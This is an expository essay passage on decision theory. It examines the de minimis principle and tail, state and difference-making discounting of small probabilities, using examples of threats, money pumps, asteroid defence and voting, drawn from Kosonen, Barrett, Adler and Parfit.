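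A defender could accept this verdict and argue that anyone entitled to ignore a possibility is also entitled to treat the two paints as equal. A more attractive reply is to let the ignored risk break ties, so that the committee chooses the safer paint. But a tie-breaker doesn't help if the dangerous paint is slightly cheaper. Suppose that at each playground it saves $1 and carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal cancer. With a death again valued at $6 million, the expected loss per playground is $6, but an analyst who ignores the risk will recommend the cheaper paint every time. After a million playgrounds, the committees have saved $1 million, and there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one child has died.

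### Whether better knowledge would help

Risk analysts Aven and Seif (2022) defend the de minimis principle in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*. They observe that the debate has mostly relied on probabilities, and they also examine views on which risk depends on uncertainty. They think the principle remains a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) clarified their argument about local and global decisions in a response, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

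A threshold for knowledge might, for example, let a regulator ignore a risk only if its estimated probability was low and the evidence for that estimate was good. This sounds sensible, because two equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson's first paper compares a coin that we have every reason to think is fair with one that we know has either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads is one half for both, but we can be much more confident of that estimate for the first coin. A cautious regulator might reasonably use a lower probability threshold, or none, when the evidence is poor.

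But as they point out, the same problems arise at every level of uncertainty that has a threshold. In the country of 100,000 villages, better evidence makes the objection stronger. If scientists have established beyond doubt that the chemical kills one person in a million, every council fully understands the risk to its own village, and the country can be almost certain that somebody will die. Requiring good evidence would keep regulators from dismissing risks that they had badly underestimated, but it wouldn't address well-understood risks that accumulate.

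### Thresholds as shortcuts

Adler thinks that de minimis thresholds are justified, if at all, only because officials have limited powers of reasoning. Imagine a perfectly rational official who wants to promote people's welfare. For any possible outcome O, such as a flood or a death from cancer, this official would value a policy at

P(O) × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (expected welfare if it doesn't).

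As P(O) falls, O gradually counts for less but never suddenly stops counting. An official who treated P(O) as zero below some threshold would often reach nearly the same answer. But they would sometimes choose a worse policy, and if calculation took no time or effort, they would have no reason to accept that. Adler reaches similarly sceptical conclusions about several other moral views, including those that give priority to health or to individual rights.

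Real officials can't use the formula in full, because it requires them to consider complete possible histories of the universe. A threshold is one way to simplify it. An agency might start with a quick estimate of the risk to the most exposed person, and do a full analysis only if that risk is above one in a million. This saves effort if the quick estimate takes little work and enough hazards fall below the threshold.

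Adler recognises that the shortcut can cause serious errors when there are many small possibilities. Suppose an agency has 200 competing models of how a chemical causes cancer, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, and ignores them all in favour of a few better-supported ones. The agency has ignored a 20 per cent chance that one of the 200 is right. If most of them imply that the chemical is much more dangerous than the favoured models do, the agency's estimate will be far too low.

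Officials also have no easy way to find out which shortcuts are worth taking. An official who compared the expected welfare of a full analysis with that of a shortcut would have to work out what the full analysis would recommend, and making that comparison takes more effort than just doing the analysis. Adler therefore thinks that some thresholds are probably justified, but that nobody has a good method for identifying them.

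He also doubts that thresholds can control officials who might otherwise favour industry. It is easy to check whether a car is travelling at 55 miles an hour, but much harder to check whether an agency has estimated a one-in-a-million risk correctly. Officials who can choose which hazards to add together have even more freedom to reach the answer they want.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a threshold is a poor shortcut if using it properly requires assessing every risk the decision-maker faces. But an agency that has already estimated the risk of each chemical can add up the estimates for those it has approved with very little extra effort. It is harder to forecast what will come next.

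### An agent with good records and fast computers

An agent that receives many threats and judges each one alone is in the same position as the village councils. It refuses every threat, however likely it becomes that somebody will carry one out. If it judges the threats together, it avoids this but needs the information that Lundgren and Stefánsson say an ordinary regulator lacks: which threats it has already refused, how far they depend on one another, and how many more to expect.

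An agent with a complete log could subtract each risk it has run from its allowance and notice when a series of supposedly unrelated requests came from the same rival. More computing power would help the agent handle dependence between threats. Fifty threats can turn out in about a quadrillion combinations, depending on which are carried out, and an agent that can't assume they are independent may have to consider a great many of these.

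Neither would tell the agent what threats are coming. Lundgren and Stefánsson's claim that this defeats even a perfectly rational agent with imperfect predictions seems too strong. Adler distinguishes limited reasoning from a lack of information, and expected utility theory exists to guide people who don't know what will happen. An agent can pool future threats by giving probabilities to different numbers of them, like the visitor who allows for a small chance of settling in the country and crossing its roads for 70 years. The agent's forecast may still be badly wrong, especially if a threatener has tried to influence it, and faster computers can't make up for poor evidence.

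But an agent that could do all this would no longer need a threshold as a shortcut, because it could weigh every small risk in full. It would need some other reason to ignore any of them, and the obvious candidate is that an agent who weighs every risk in full will pay Pascal's mugger. Adler does not address that problem, since he takes expected utility theory to be the best available account of choice under uncertainty. Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside the arguments for thresholds based on the St. Petersburg game and similar cases, because they think the flaws they have found are serious enough to reject the principle anyway. Someone who refuses to pay the mugger may disagree, and can still look for a better way to apply a threshold to the total.

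## Tail discounting: a threshold applied to the whole gamble

An agent that follows tail discounting treats everything that might happen as a single gamble, ranks the outcomes from worst to best, and ignores a thin slice of probability at each end. Kosonen arrives at this rule through three simpler ones, whose failures explain its form.

### Why the simpler rules fail

The first repair to naive discounting is to add a tie-breaker, which would let the playground committee choose the safer paint. Under what Kosonen calls lexical discounting, the agent first compares two prospects as a naive discounter would, and compares their full expected utilities only if that first comparison is a tie.

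It still violates statewise dominance. Suppose the threshold is 3 per cent. Prospect A pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing. Prospect B is the same except in one state, with probability 0.01, where it pays $100 and A pays $10. B is therefore better. But the chance of $100 is below the threshold in both prospects, so the agent discards that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities. A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, while B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5, so the agent chooses A. B is valued lower because the agent discards more of its probability, and rescaling shifts half of the discarded probability to the outcome in which B pays nothing.

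State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. In this example, the agent would ignore the same two states for both prospects, find the prospects tied, and use the tie-breaker to choose B. A problem arises when a third prospect is added. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random.

| Prospect | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
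|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent treats two numbers as one state if each prospect it is comparing pays the same on both. When it compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is just enough to count, so A is worth $20 and beats B. When it compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state, which the agent ignores, so B wins by $10 to $1. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so it ignores both, and C wins by $1 to $0. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

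The agent could avoid this cycle by considering all three prospects at once. It would then ignore numbers 1 and 2 and choose B. But if somebody withdrew C, which the agent wasn't going to choose, it would switch from B to A. Someone could therefore make the agent pass up A by adding a suitable third option. Kosonen also considers comparing each prospect separately with a fixed baseline, such as getting nothing. That brings back the dominance violation, because the agent may ignore a state when it evaluates one prospect and count the same state when it evaluates another.

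### Trimming both ends

Kosonen credits tail discounting to Beckstead and Thomas. On her exact definition, an agent with threshold t evaluates a prospect X as follows:

1. It lists the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. It removes probability from the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on, until it has removed exactly t. It may remove only part of the last outcome's probability.
3. It removes exactly t from the best outcomes in the same way.
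4. It divides each remaining probability by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one, and works out the expected utility.

If p*(o) is what remains of the probability of outcome o after the trimming, the tail-discounted value is

TD(X) = Σ p*(o) × u(o) / (1 − 2t).

The agent prefers the prospect with the higher value, and uses full expected utilities to break ties.

In the lexical example, the agent trims 3 per cent from the top of each prospect. It removes the 1 per cent chance of $100 and 2 percentage points of the chance of $10 from A, and the 2 per cent chance of $100 and 1 percentage point of the chance of $10 from B. A 0.48 chance of $10 remains in each, so both prospects are worth 0.48/0.94 × $10, or about $5.11. The tie-breaker then favours B, at $6.90 against $6 for A.

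The agent must trim exactly t from each end. If it dropped only the outcomes that fall entirely within a tail, it would drop 1 per cent from A and 2 per cent from B, and would again prefer A. Exact trimming also removes the sudden jump at the threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a naive discounter treats a 0.99 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000 as no loss and a 1.01 per cent chance as a loss of 10,100. A tail discounter treats the second as a loss of about 102, because it counts only the excess over the threshold. Since the rule depends on the order of the outcomes, a threatener gains or loses almost nothing by rewording one punishment as a thousand slightly different ones.

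### Twenty strangers and one loss

Now apply the rule to threats. The threshold t is 0.01. Each stranger has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out his threat if the agent refuses him, and all of them threaten the same loss of 1,000,000, which the agent can suffer only once. (They might all threaten to burn down the same house.)

With ten strangers, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 0.00996. The agent trims all of it and pays nobody. With twenty strangers, the total risk is about 0.0198. The agent removes 0.01 of this, divides the remaining 0.0098 by 0.98, and values the danger at about 10,011. With nineteen strangers, the same calculation gives about 9,010. The agent would therefore pay up to about 1,001 to be rid of any one of the twenty, though it would pay nothing to a stranger who came alone.

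Suppose each stranger asks for 400. While more than ten threats remain, removing one is worth at least 964 to the agent, so it pays the stranger. After ten payments, the total risk falls below the threshold and the agent ignores the remaining threats. The agent counts refusing everyone as a loss of 10,011, paying everyone as a loss of 8,000, and paying only ten as a loss of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser would pay all twenty, because its average loss from refusing would be about 19,800.

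The tail discounter thus does much better than the agent that judged each threat alone and refused every one. It still runs a risk of nearly 1 per cent, with an average loss of about 9,955. It could have removed that risk by paying another 4,000. But new strangers can't push the ignored risk above 1 per cent, as long as they all belong to the same gamble. The rule doesn't determine what period the gamble should cover. If ten such strangers came every year and the agent judged each year separately, it would never pay, and after 70 years the chance that it had suffered the loss would be about even.

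### What the strangers gain by working together

Pooling the risks gives the strangers back some leverage, and how much depends on how many of them there are.

| Number of strangers | Total risk | Most the agent would pay to be rid of them all | Amount per stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.095% | 964 | 88 |
| 20 | 1.981% | 10,011 | 501 |
| 100 | 9.521% | 86,947 | 869 |

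A maximiser, by contrast, would pay 1,000 to a lone stranger and about 981 to one of twenty, since one of the others may burn the house down anyway. Having other strangers make threats therefore doesn't help a stranger who faces a maximiser, but a tail discounter will pay him nothing unless at least ten others make threats too.

He also needs to agree with them about prices. If twenty strangers make separate offers, the agent has to buy off only ten, and it will choose the cheapest. A stranger who holds out for 1,000 risks being one of the ten who get nothing, so each has a reason to undercut the others. A syndicate that offered to withdraw all twenty threats as a package could ask for nearly 10,011. It could also recruit more members, since the agent ignores ten threats but will pay to reduce the number once there are eleven.

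The value of the package also depends on how the threats are related. If all twenty relied on the same box of matches, the total risk could be as low as 0.1 per cent, and the agent would pay nothing. If at most one of them could be carried out, the total risk would be exactly 2 per cent, and the package would be worth about 10,204.

The other risks need not come from threateners. Kosonen points out that a tail discounter pays Pascal's mugger if it already has a non-negligible chance, for some unrelated reason, of getting something as good as the mugger's reward. The same is true of losses. If faulty wiring gives the house a 2 per cent chance of burning down, a single stranger with a 1 in 1,000 threat has leverage of 1,000, because the wiring has used up the whole allowance for ignored losses. The stranger gains this leverage without making his threat more credible, and he may not know about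 the wiring.

Threats of different sizes also interact. Suppose one stranger has a 0.9 per cent chance of inflicting a loss of 10^18, another has a 0.5 per cent chance of burning down the house, and they can't both act. The agent would ignore either of them alone, but together they pose a 1.4 per cent risk. Because the agent trims the worst outcomes first, it removes the whole chance of the larger loss and leaves a 0.4 per cent chance of the fire. After rescaling, that is an expected loss of about 4,082. Withdrawing either threat would bring the total risk below the threshold, so each stranger has leverage of 4,082. The first can't increase his leverage by threatening a larger loss. But if he found an accomplice with a further 0.2 per cent chance of inflicting the same loss, their combined chance would exceed the threshold, and the agent would pay on the scale of Pascal's mugging.

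Kosonen describes a closely related rule, stochastic discounting, that depends more abruptly on the number of strangers. It counts the whole of any risk that exceeds the threshold instead of trimming it. Against ten strangers the agent would still pay nothing, but an eleventh would raise the counted loss from zero to 10,945. Any one of the eleven could then ask for nearly 11,000, compared with 964 from a tail discounter.

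### The Independence money pump

Tail discounting satisfies statewise dominance in the earlier examples, but it violates the Independence axiom. If an agent prefers X to Y, the axiom requires it to prefer a 40 per cent chance of X to a 40 per cent chance of Y, if the other 60 per cent is the same in both. A tail discounter may reverse its preference, because mixing makes each outcome less probable. Kosonen uses gambles for prizes and losses to show how somebody could profit from this, and her argument also works with a threat.

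There is a 40 per cent chance that a stranger will come to the agent's door tomorrow. If he comes, he will demand 400, and if the agent refuses, there is a 2 per cent chance that he will cause a loss of 1,000,000. The threshold is again 1 per cent. Today a lawyer offers the agent a contract, priced at 100, that would prevent the agent from paying the stranger. Assume that the contract would not deter the stranger, since a contract that did might be worth buying on any theory.

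1. If the stranger comes, the agent will compare paying, which costs 400, with refusing. The 2 per cent risk exceeds the threshold by 1 point, so refusing counts as a loss of 0.01/0.98 × 1,000,000, or about 10,204. The agent will pay.
2. Seen from today, a plan to refuse carries a 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8 per cent chance of the large loss. That is below the threshold, so the plan costs nothing.
3. A plan to pay carries a 40 per cent chance of losing 400. The agent trims 1 point from this and values the plan at 0.39/0.98 × 400, a cost of about 159.
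4. The agent therefore wants its future self to refuse, but foresees that it will pay. Declining the contract costs 159 in effect, and signing it costs 100. It signs.

If the stranger comes, the agent will refuse him, as the contract requires. But it could have turned down both the lawyer and the stranger, and it would then have been 100 better off whatever happened. The lawyer gets the 100 without risking or giving up anything.

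This agent buys a commitment so that it will take a risk it would otherwise have paid to avoid, whereas the agent in the case of the firm and its confidential files bought one to protect itself from a series of risks it would otherwise have ignored. An expected-utility maximiser would have no reason to buy this commitment. Its expected loss is 160 if it plans to pay and 8,000 if it plans to refuse, so today it prefers the plan to pay, and tomorrow it will still prefer to pay.

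Given its preferences, the agent was never going to refuse the stranger without a contract, so one might argue that refusing for free was not an option and the 100 was not wasted. Kosonen answers that this defence takes for granted the preferences being evaluated, and that an agent with different preferences would have kept its money in the same circumstances.

### Ways out of the pump

The agent made its mistake by looking ahead. A myopic agent instead chooses whatever looks best now, without asking what it will do later. It turns down the lawyer because it thinks it can already refuse the stranger for free, but if the stranger comes, it changes its mind and pays him. Kosonen shows that reversing the order of the offers traps this agent too. Suppose it has already told its bank to pay the stranger 400 if he comes, and somebody offers to cancel the instruction for 10. The agent counts the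 instruction as a cost of 159, so it accepts. If the stranger comes, it pays him anyway and has wasted 10. A myopic agent will also keep staking each win on a 1 in 100 chance of a much larger one if every gamble looks good by itself, so it can end up pursuing a prize whose overall probability is far below its threshold.

A resolute agent sticks to its earlier plans. It decides today to refuse, declines the contract, and refuses the stranger tomorrow even though it would then rather pay. This costs it nothing in advance, and running a 2 per cent risk to keep to a plan is not obviously mad. In Kosonen's version with prizes, the resolute agent only has to keep a sure good outcome instead of gambling on a very good one, and she agrees that one could accept this.

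Kosonen's objection uses a negative version of the case in which the danger is much greater. Suppose there is only a 2 per cent chance that the stranger will come, but if he does, there is a 49 per cent chance that he will act on a refusal. The combined probability is 0.98 per cent, which is below the threshold, so today the plan to refuse still seems to lose nothing, and any plan to pay looks worse, even if the stranger wants only a penny. If he comes, the resolute agent will therefore refuse to pay a penny despite an almost even chance of losing 1,000,000. The loss could be a billion times larger without changing the plan. If the chance of the visit were only slightly above the threshold, the agent would stick to the plan even when the loss was nearly certain to follow a refusal. Kosonen concludes that "no reasonable view recommends this".

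A defender could reply that the point of being resolute is to carry out plans that look bad in the moment, and that anyone who calls the plan irrational is assuming that the agent was wrong to ignore a 0.98 per cent risk. Kosonen considers both replies. The second has some force, since a 1 per cent threshold is implausibly high and she uses such figures only for convenience. With Monton's threshold, the agent would face the terrible choice only after an event with a probability of about 1 in a quadrillion. But a lower threshold only makes the choice rarer, not better when it arises. Even an agent that isn't resolute would sign a free contract today that forced it to refuse, so the problem can arise without an exploiter.

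Another proposal is self-regulation, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed developed for agents with circular preferences. The agent avoids an option if later choices it would find acceptable at the time could lead from there to a result it would not choose from the full list. Kosonen extends the rule from results to plans so that it applies to gambles. Here the best plan is to refuse for free, but the agent ends up refusing at a cost of 100 if it signs the contract and paying the stranger if it doesn't. It would choose neither plan from the full list, so the rule doesn't settle whether to sign.

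A narrower rule would only forbid the agent from paying for a plan it could keep for free. This blocks the earlier contract, but the agent can still overpay. In the example of the instruction to the bank, suppose the agent can cancel the instruction for 10 and remain free to pay the stranger later, or cancel it for 20 with a contract that prevents it from paying. It foresees that after the first deal it would pay the stranger anyway and waste the 10, so it takes the second. The rule allows this because the agent didn't already have a plan to refuse. But refusing would have cost only 10 if the agent had taken the first deal and then not paid the stranger.

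So Kosonen tries a rule that forbids the agent to pay more for a plan that it could get for less. The agent now declines both cancellations and, in the original case, the lawyer's contract too. But it then pays the stranger if he comes, which it regards today as costing 159, when the forbidden contract would have cost 100. It is hard to see why an agent should reject the better option for being overpriced if that leaves it with the worse one. A maximiser would approve of the result, but for reasons that the tail discounter rejects. The lawyer can also get round the rule by adding a clause that makes the stranger's visit a billionth less likely. The contract is then a different plan, so the rule no longer forbids it, and the agent will pay 100 for a benefit it would hardly notice.

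### Barrett's defence

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, grants that agents who ignore tiny probabilities are open to money pumps but replies that the alternative is worse. He calls a theory fanatical if it holds that, for any certain gain and any probability, however small, a chance of that size at a large enough prize would be better. Moderate theories deny this. He thinks we should start as moderates, because fanaticism is so hard to believe, and give up moderation only if its problems are more serious than those of fanaticism.

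Barrett's own example of a pump involves two boxes, with a 10 per cent chance that both are winners. If they are, the risky box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and the safe box contains $1,000. If not, the risky box contains $20 and the safe one $10. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the agent ignores the chance of $1,000,000 and values the risky box at $20. Barrett values the safe box at $109, while exact trimming gives about $65, but at either value the agent will pay to get the safe box instead. It then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the chance of $1,000,000 is now one half, and the risky box is far better. If they aren't, the risky box is better by $10. In either case the agent pays again to swap, although it could have taken the risky box for free at the start.

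The money pump against the fanatic uses the St. Petersburg game. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for the ordinary game and can swap it for a ticket to a separate game that pays one dollar more for any given number of flips. The second ticket is slightly better, so the fanatic pays a little to swap. The second game is then played and pays some finite sum. Because the fanatic values the unplayed first ticket above any finite sum, it will pay any finite price to get that ticket back. The tail discounter avoids this loss by trimming away the very long games that make the ticket so valuable. It may waste money in the pump with the boxes, but Barrett notes that the fanatic's loss has no limit.

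This is a good reply to anyone who offers money pumps as a reason to become a fanatic. Kosonen also acknowledges that agents with unbounded utilities have this trouble whether or not they ignore small probabilities. The reply is less useful to someone choosing among all the available theories because, as Barrett concedes, an agent can avoid these inconsistencies by putting suitable bounds on value or utility. He rejects bounds mainly because they lead to bad choices in other cases. For example, if the world already contains so many happy lives that its value is close to the upper limit, a 90 per cent chance of adding an astronomical number more could be worth less than saving a thousand for certain. The fanatic's foolishness also doesn't make it any more sensible to refuse the stranger a penny in the face of a 49 per cent risk. If both theories have disastrous implications, that may be a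 reason to reject both.

### A vague threshold, and counting only differences

The devil's series of tickets poses another problem for moderates. Beckstead and Thomas use it to argue that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the agent should make all 50,000 swaps. On a non-transitive theory, each swap is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first. On a timid theory, such as tail discounting, the agent should refuse some swap that slightly lowers the probability, however much the prize grows. Barrett answers that "negligible" is a vague word, like "heap" or "bald". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but we don't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no small reduction seems to make a probability negligible, though some probabilities clearly are.

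This makes a timid refusal less surprising, but the agent still has to decide whom to pay. Ten strangers have no leverage if their total risk is clearly negligible, and a hundred clearly have some, but it may now be unclear whether eleven do. An undated draft, *In Defense of Timidity*, tries to be more definite by setting a fixed threshold, such as one in a trillion, with a range around it, such as one in a billion to one in a quadrillion. The agent may adjust the threshold within the range when a prospect just below it has a much greater expected value than one above it. This rule helps a mugger, because if the probability of his threat falls anywhere in the range, he can enlarge the threat until the agent adjusts the threshold to include it.

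Barrett is more troubled that unrelated risks, like the faulty wiring, can change a tail discounter's choices. He imagines a choice between a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives and research with a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 lives. A tail discounter chooses the charity. But if there is already a 1 per cent chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever it does, it chooses the research, even though the research is no more likely to make a difference. One might think that a choice ideally shouldn't depend on parts of the world it can't affect. Barrett notes, citing a proof by Jeffrey Sanford Russell, that if value has no upper limit, no theory can satisfy both a general version of this principle and stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one prospect to another if the first offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value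 and a higher chance of reaching some.

Barrett prefers difference-making discounting, which ignores extreme differences instead of extreme outcomes. The agent compares each option with doing nothing, works out how much better or worse the option would make things in every state, and ignores the differences at either extreme. Barrett accepts that this rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance. It handles the wiring case because a lone stranger's threat adds only 0.1 per cent to the risk whatever state the wiring is in, so the agent ignores the threat.

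It also changes the result with the twenty strangers. If the agent's baseline is to refuse everyone, paying one of them 400 lowers the chance of the loss by about 0.1 percentage points, which the agent ignores, so it refuses. It also rejects an offer to remove ten threats for 4,000, because that lowers the chance by only 0.986 points. But if a syndicate offers to withdraw all twenty threats for 8,000, the agent counts the reduction of 1.98 points, values it at 10,011, and accepts. Strangers who make separate offers therefore no longer gain leverage from one another's threats, but they can still gain by selling their withdrawals together. If they make only separate offers, the agent refuses every one, however large the total risk becomes.

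Moving the baseline creates a further weakness, which Barrett illustrates with another pump. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and the agent is certain to receive $1,000,000. For a small fee, it can exchange this for a 95 per cent chance of the money plus a sure $50. It ignores the 5-point drop and accepts. From this new baseline, it pays a second fee to move to a 90 per cent chance plus a sure $100. It is then offered the original certainty back. This 10-point improvement is too large to ignore, so it pays a third fee and ends where it began. An exploiter could do more harm by leaving out the last offer and continuing to trade the agent down 5 points at a time. The rival who asked the firm for one confidential file a day could use the same method, because each disclosure becomes part of the baseline for the next.

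## Many agents who each ignore a small chance

The firm gives away too many files because it ignores the small difference that each one makes. A group of people can fail in the same way, even if they all want the same result. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Many agents each control a defence system that has only a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, and firing a system has a small downside.

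Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Firing one costs 10, and a collision would be a loss of a billion. If everyone fires, the total cost is a million, and the chance that at least one system stops the asteroid is 99.3 per cent. A defender who uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 sees three possibilities:

| Her choice | The asteroid hits whatever she does | Only her shot would stop it | The asteroid doesn't hit, whatever she does |
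|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Collision, and she pays 10 | No collision, and she pays 10 | No collision, and she pays 10 |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

The chance that her shot makes the difference is at most 1 in 20,000, which is what it would be if nobody else fired. If everyone else fires, it is about 1 in 3 million, because her shot matters only if all the others miss. She ignores chances this small, so she considers only that firing would leave her 10 worse off. She and the other 99,999 therefore do nothing, and the asteroid hits. An expected-utility maximiser would fire whatever the others did, since even a 1 in 3 million chance of preventing the collision is worth over 300.

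This defender ignores small differences, as in state discounting. A tail discounter, by contrast, fires if it expects at least two others to fire, because the chance of success with its own shot is then above the threshold. It also fires alone if the asteroid has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing anyway.

Kosonen offers a variant for rules that ignore improbable outcomes, with many asteroids that are each unlikely to hit the Earth and defence systems that can each target only one. With 13,863 asteroids and a 1 in 20,000 chance of each hitting, there is an even chance of at least one collision. A defender who judges her own target separately from the others would ignore its small chance of hitting and not fire, but a tail discounter that considers the total risk to the Earth would again fire.

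### When each does better and all do worse

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a case an Each-We Dilemma if people together do worse by a theory's standards when each of them does better by those standards. In the usual examples, each person does what is best for himself, and everybody ends up worse off than if nobody had. Parfit held that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, can't produce such dilemmas because they give everyone the same aims. The defenders have the same aim and still fail, so Parfit's claim doesn't extend to consequentialists who ignore small chances.

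He did not think that a theory must be wrong if it fails collectively. Each person can do best for himself by following the theory of self-interest, even while everyone suffers from everyone else's choices. Someone who favors thresholds could likewise say that the rule is only about individual rationality. But selfish people don't share an aim, so one person's loss can be another's success, whereas the people defending the Earth all want it to survive, and they all fail to get what they wanted when the asteroid hits.

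### Better for everyone but worse overall

A threshold can also cause problems when a single act affects many people. In Kosonen's case, a person fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Suppose 18,000 people are there, and the bullet has a 90 per cent chance of hitting one of them, with everyone equally likely to be hit. The excitement is worth 1 to each person, and the injury is a loss of 1,000,000.

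Each person's risk is 1 in 20,000, so with Buffon's threshold each ignores it and counts the shot as a gain of 1. But anyone who considers the crowd as a whole can't ignore a 90 per cent chance of an injury, and will weigh an average loss of 900,000 against a total gain of 18,000.

This conflicts with the Ex Ante Pareto principle, which holds that if one prospect is better than another for every person, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means judged before the outcome is known.) Expected-utility maximisers avoid the conflict here because each counts the shot as a loss of 49, and 18,000 such losses add up to the overall loss of 882,000. Kosonen rejects the principle because anyone who combined it with a threshold would have to permit terrible harms for almost no benefit, as long as somebody spread the risk widely enough.

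One might blame the conflict on inequality, since one person suffers for the entertainment of the rest. The philosopher Jacob Nebel defends a weaker principle that avoids this complication. It covers only prospects in which everyone who exists is equally well off and everyone who might exist has the same chance of existing (Barrington 2022, *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*). Nebel argues that if only one person might exist, whatever is better for that person is better overall, and that adding another person for whom the same prospect is better can't make it worse. So the principle holds for any number of people.

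Kosonen denies the second step. In her example, each couple can give up a guaranteed mediocre life for their child in return for a tiny chance of an excellent one. Adding a single couple can raise the combined chance above the threshold. The mediocre life is still better for each child, but if an excellent life is valuable enough, the gamble is now better overall.

Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, considers this result useful because giving up Nebel's principle blocks his argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. On that view, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Barrington replies that this way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is worse than accepting it. If we rank excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones and also ignore improbable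 states one by one, we can end up preferring near-certain hell to near-certain heaven for any number of people.

Even Kosonen regards the mismatch between what is better for each and what is better overall as a drawback of discounting. The mismatch isn't entirely strange, since we often let people favour their own family. A couple may reasonably choose the safe life for their child without asking what would be best if every couple did the same, but the person with the gun can't justify their choice that way.

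### Parfit on small chances

Parfit counted ignoring small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He first argued this in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* replying to writers who claimed that a utilitarian should ignore very small chances and therefore has no reason to vote.

His example is an American presidential election in which one vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There are 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is

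(average benefit per American × 200 million) / 100 million, minus the cost of voting.

The expected net benefit of voting is twice the average benefit per American, minus the cost of voting. So voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half that cost. Parfit thought only someone pretty cynical would doubt that the benefit is that large. He also asked whether a nuclear engineer could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it is irrational to think about the same chance of killing one.

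The book adds a second argument. Suppose engineers ignore chances of one in a million or less, and each component in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, people run this risk a million times in ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

Someone who applies a threshold to the total probability can accept the argument about components, because the total is large. The argument about voting is harder for them to accept, since a single vote has only a 1 in 100 million chance of making a difference. Parfit counts that chance because so many people would benefit. He concludes that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored", but Pascal's mugger relies on the same principle. Still, the engineer's one-in-a-million chance of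 killing a million people is hard to dismiss. The engineer could count it under Monton's threshold but not under Buffon's.

Parfit treats imperceptible effects as a separate matter. If a thousand people each add a pint to a water-cart for a thousand thirsty men, each pint may make no noticeable difference to any of the men, but Parfit thinks everyone should contribute. He admits it is plausible to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but finds it implausible to say that a very small chance is no chance. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's account does. Such an assessment would be little help to someone who then ignored the small probabilities.

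### A threat against a whole city

Suppose a stranger tells a city of 20,000 households that he will burn down one house, chosen at random from those that haven't paid him 10. Everybody believes him. Each household expects the others to refuse, so its own risk is 1 in 20,000. If they all use Buffon's threshold, nobody pays and one house is certain to burn, a loss of 1,000,000. The households could have prevented it for 200,000 in total.

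The stranger gets nothing, but he can easily change this by threatening only the 10,000 households north of the river. Each then faces a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, which is just large enough for them to consider. Each would pay up to 100, or 1,000,000 altogether, although he is still threatening to burn only one house. With 10,001 households he would again get nothing. He could also threaten the city council. A council that looks at the whole city regards the fire as certain and would pay up to 1,000,000 to prevent it. A council that accepted Ex Ante Pareto might refuse, on the ground that refusing is better for every household.

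So a large population of threshold agents is well protected from a stranger who wants money and doesn't know how to choose his targets, but badly protected from one who wants a house to burn, because he can threaten everybody and know that nobody will try to stop him.

### One agent whose payments each make little difference

A single agent can have the same problem. Suppose 13,863 strangers threaten to burn down the same house, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so, and each asks for 10. Considering the threats together, the agent sees an even chance of losing 1,000,000. But paying one stranger lowers that chance by only 1 in 40,000. If the agent ignores differences smaller than 1 in 10,000, it will pay nobody, just as Barrett's difference-making discounter refused each of the twenty strangers who made separate offers.

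Parfit describes similar dilemmas within one life, in which a person does better at each time but worse over time. His example is untidiness. At any moment he will best achieve his aims by not wasting energy on tidying up, but if he never tidies, he achieves less at every later time. The agent with the strangers has a simpler problem, since its aims never change and its only mistake is to keep comparing a payment with the wrong thing.

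The agent could compare whole plans instead. Paying everyone costs 138,630 and removes an even chance of losing 1,000,000, so it is clearly better than paying nobody. But the agent might then leave out two payments to save 20, because this would raise the risk by slightly less than 1 in 10,000, which it ignores. It could repeat this reasoning until it was paying nobody again. To avoid this, the agent can compare every plan with paying nobody and count the whole reduction in risk whenever that reduction reaches the threshold. Leaving out two payments then saves 20 but gives up about 100 of expected benefit, so the agent pays everyone.

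### Asking what the group can do

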